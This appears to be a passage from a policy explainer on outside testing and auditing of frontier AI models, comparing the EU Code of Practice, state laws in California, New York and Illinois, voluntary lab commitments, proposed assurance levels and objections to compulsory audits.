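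Under Appendix 3.4, evaluators should receive enough computing power and, where appropriate, access to the model's internal activity, its reasoning text and a helpful-only version. The company may not store or analyse their test prompts and answers without permission. The appendix gives 20 working days as an example of a suitable access period for most risks, not as a fixed minimum, so the shorter access that OpenAI and Google reported for their 2026 models isn't automatically a breach.

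A company can skip outside tests if its new model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process or was on the market before the code appeared. The company must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. It must also run quick benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities, and any noticeable increase in scores over the earlier model must make no real difference to the risk. A small, cheap model could often qualify, but a clear advance at the frontier should not. The company runs those benchmarks itself, so whether any outsider tests the model depends partly on the company's own results.

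The other exception applies when a company can't find a qualified evaluator. The company must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 working days, and must take the missing evidence into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The exception is sensible in a field with so few specialists, but a company could also use it by rejecting applicants as unqualified, unless the AI Office challenges that judgement.

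Signatories to the Code of Practice must complete the full assessment before they put a model on the market. The report they submit before release must cover any outside evaluations, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The deadline appears to allow outside tests to finish after a company's own staff are already using the model widely, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

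### Disclosure in California and New York

SB 53 and the RAISE Act share most of their definitions and thresholds with the Illinois law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. They cover developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. The heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a frontier AI framework that sets out how they manage catastrophic risks. The Illinois law defines these as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

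With each new frontier model, a large developer also summarises its assessments of these risks and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. This would help readers of a system card that doesn't mention outside evaluators, because the developer would have to say whether it used any. But the developer might be able to comply with a sentence saying that outside experts helped with the biology tests, without giving their names, their fees or how long they spent on the work.

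Advocates wanted both states to require audits. Neither law kept that requirement, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois adopted the requirement in SB 315, which passed the state senate 52 to 5 and the house 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the law as part of a shift from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to show that their procedures work.

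Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the audit requirements. From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. A company that becomes a large developer after that date has 90 days before the duty applies. The auditor must have demonstrated competence in frontier model safety, and its fee can't depend on the findings. The report must cover the company's compliance, any material deviations, the company's internal controls, the audit method and any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign it. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

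The auditor checks whether the company followed a framework that the company itself wrote. The framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk. An auditor can verify a promise to have outsiders test every new model for biological risk much more easily than a promise to consult outsiders "where appropriate".

A company can be fined for breaking its own framework, which may encourage vague promises. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even for a company at the revenue threshold, those are only 0.2% and 0.6% of a year's revenue, so bad publicity may matter more than the fine.

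The developer also decides what to redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify the redactions where it safely can. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the full report. The developer has to keep an unredacted copy for as long as it deploys the model plus five years, so investigators might be able to obtain it through the courts.

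A federal law could replace the state audit, but only if it required independent audits too. One proposal, the "Great American AI Act", would require large developers to hire verification organisations licensed by the federal government. In July 2026 it was still a discussion draft by two members of Congress, one from each party. A Virginia law directs officials to study a similar system.

### California's rules for auditors

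California has passed laws to regulate auditors but does not yet require anyone to hire one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. SB 813 lets the state's Government Operations Agency approve auditors as "independent verification organizations" (IVOs). Under the enacted text, republished in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to engage an IVO or undergo an audit.

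An IVO may take market-rate fees from the company it assesses but may not depend on that company operationally or let it control the conclusions. The agency must create a procedure for suspending or removing IVOs on grounds that include conflicts of interest, poor records and cybersecurity lapses. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of the bill would have set up a state commission to publish minimum and advanced standards for assessing AI systems.

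AB 1405 applies to a wider group. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors can't evaluate their own earlier work or assign someone who was responsible for the matter under review at the audited company within the previous 12 months. A former OpenAI employee could therefore audit OpenAI immediately after leaving if the audit didn't concern that person's old job.

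If a model causes harm and the company is sued, the fact that it had an audit under SB 813's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq expects courts to treat the audit as a possible point in the company's favour. The audit could also count against a company that received a critical report and ignored it.

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered the agency to bring some deadlines forward. It now has until 1 May 2027, instead of the start of 2028, to publish the criteria for IVOs. The order also called for expert recommendations by 16 November 2026 on stationing IVOs inside labs and having them verify the labs' safety frameworks and risk assessments. If California made such checks compulsory, it would require more than Illinois does.

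All of these state laws leave the choice of auditor to the developer. Illinois and SB 813 forbid fees that depend on the result, but auditors still have a reason to please the developer if they want to be hired again.

### Would an annotation vendor count?

Annotation vendors would rarely count as outside evaluators under these texts. The EU chapter's glossary mentions human annotators when describing how to run a good test, and suggests preventing biased labels by hiding information from annotators or by reporting inter-annotator agreement. A vendor that follows a lab's instructions to write prompts or label answers is contributing to an internal evaluation, so its work would not satisfy Appendix 3.5. A vendor that designed and ran its own test might qualify if it had the right expertise. Scale AI would have trouble qualifying as independent for a test of a Meta model because Meta owns a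 stake in it.

The disclosure laws concern catastrophic risks, so they don't cover much of what vendors do. They probably wouldn't cover Scale's test of ordinary harmful requests to Muse Spark. They might cover Handshake AI's jailbreak tests if those examined, for example, whether users could get instructions for a biological weapon. A lab that bought all the prompts for its own biology test from a vendor could probably still report that no third-party evaluator took part.

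Vendors could also apply to be auditors, but their other business would often disqualify them. The Illinois ban on financial interests should stop Scale from auditing Meta. It is less clear whether the ban would stop a vendor that no lab owns but that sells a lab $50 million of training data a year. AB 1405 is stricter here, since it counts business interests that could reasonably be expected to impair objectivity. Its ban on auditors reviewing their own work would also exclude a vendor that built the tests or labels under review.

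Specialist evaluators fit the EU code much better than the American audit laws. Irregular's hacking tests measure what a model can do, not whether a company follows its framework, so Irregular could probably keep running them in California without registering. It would need to register if a company used the tests as part of an audit of whether it complies with state law.

### Voluntary promises

Government testing in the United States has relied on the labs' consent. In August 2024 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. CAISI has since tested models including GPT-5.5.

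In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this. Some of the four organisations that OpenAI chose in November will examine training as it happens, whereas METR's investigation at Anthropic covers past incidents.

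On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that appointed a lenient auditor would risk criticism but no penalty.

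By December 2026, only two of the six texts in the table, the EU code and SB 53, were in effect. The first compulsory audit in Illinois was at least a year away, and California had yet to approve its first IVO. OpenAI's embedded assessments had gone further than any of the state audit schemes, but OpenAI can end them at any time.

### Four levels of assurance

The laws do not specify how deeply an auditor should investigate. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can support. Charnock and colleagues proposed separate access levels, which describe what an evaluator can see and do.

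| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of the information the company provides; conclusions mainly concern one system | Best current practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Less of what the company says; the auditor sees more confidential material and examines the whole company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Less again, across the company's systems and procedures | Not yet feasible |
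| AAL-4 | Nothing that could hide a significant deception | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a lab claims that the model it released is the one the auditor tested. At AAL-1 the auditor would probably have to accept the claim. At AAL-2 it might compare release records and interview engineers. At AAL-4 it would need to be able to detect forged records. Google's late changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro show that this question can arise in practice.

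Brundage and colleagues place even the best current assessments at AAL-1, so a favourable finding still depends heavily on the lab's honesty. They want audits to cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would look at the whole company, including how it uses models internally and makes safety decisions, because even an unreleased model can cause harm. A finding would lapse when the conditions behind it changed. Illinois audits, by contrast, happen once a year, and a developer might release several models between them.

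The paper also recommends an accreditation programme with several tiers and specialty endorsements, so an auditor might be approved to assess cybersecurity but not biology. A separate non-profit body would oversee the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. The government would have final approval of the body's standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Under California's IVO scheme, the state can already remove an IVO's status.

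### Five objections to compulsory audits

There may be too few people to do the work. Brundage and colleagues accept that the field must grow quickly without lowering its standards. They suggest that organisations lacking some of the expertise subcontract or form consortia. MultiState notes that the late start in Illinois gives auditors about a year and a half from the law's passage to prepare.

Yearly audits alone may not need many people. If 15 developers each needed ten auditors for three months, that would be 450 months of work a year, or about 38 full-time jobs. Testing every important release for every serious risk would take far more people, and only a handful of organisations have much experience testing for biological risks or deception. The shortage of experienced testers is therefore a better argument for phasing in compulsory tests than for delaying audits of company procedures.

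Audits could also turn into box-ticking, which Brundage and colleagues list among the most urgent problems. They propose letting auditors choose their own measures and change the scope when they find something unexpected, while outside researchers study the quality of audits and publish the results. The experience with certified pollution auditors in Gujarat suggests that accreditation won't be enough, so the oversight body would also need to repeat some of the auditors' work.

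This problem is more basic in Illinois, where an auditor could correctly report that a company had followed its framework even if the framework was weak. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors judge a company against regulations and the industry's best practice as well as its own policies, which would reveal a weak framework.

Cost is a weaker objection for the companies these laws cover. A $5 million audit would cost 1% of annual revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold and 0.005% for one with $100 billion. Costs could add up if several governments each required similar audits. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed the California bills partly because state rules could further fragment regulation, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). SB 813 partly addresses this concern by requiring the agency to accept audits done for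 similar requirements where practicable. Brundage and colleagues want to automate parts of the work and use insurance and government purchasing rules to give companies a commercial reason to pay for it.

Deeper audits would give outsiders access to more secrets. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under strict terms. They suggest that only some members of an audit team see the most sensitive documents, on the company's premises, and that an AI system summarise material too secret to share directly. Auditors would then rely partly on the AI system instead of the company, so someone independent would have to check that its summaries left out nothing important. The incidents at Irregular showed that there are security risks besides leaks, so accreditation should cover how evaluators isolate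 their tests.

The largest companies might shape the system to suit themselves. OpenAI supported both California laws, perhaps out of a sincere interest in safety, a wish for predictable rules, or both. SB 813 requires the agency's working groups to include both safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Those engineers know where an audit could go wrong, but their employers would benefit from standards they already meet. Besides changes to disclosure and payment, Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts that prevent companies from seeking out a lenient auditor.

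Auditors have interests of their own. Some of the people who wrote the paper work for METR, Apollo, Transluce or the product-testing company UL Solutions, all of which could gain work or influence if audits became compulsory. The proposal may still be right, but auditors shouldn't write the standards alone. California's agency could publish each working group member's recommendations, employer and financial ties before it settles the criteria in 2027.
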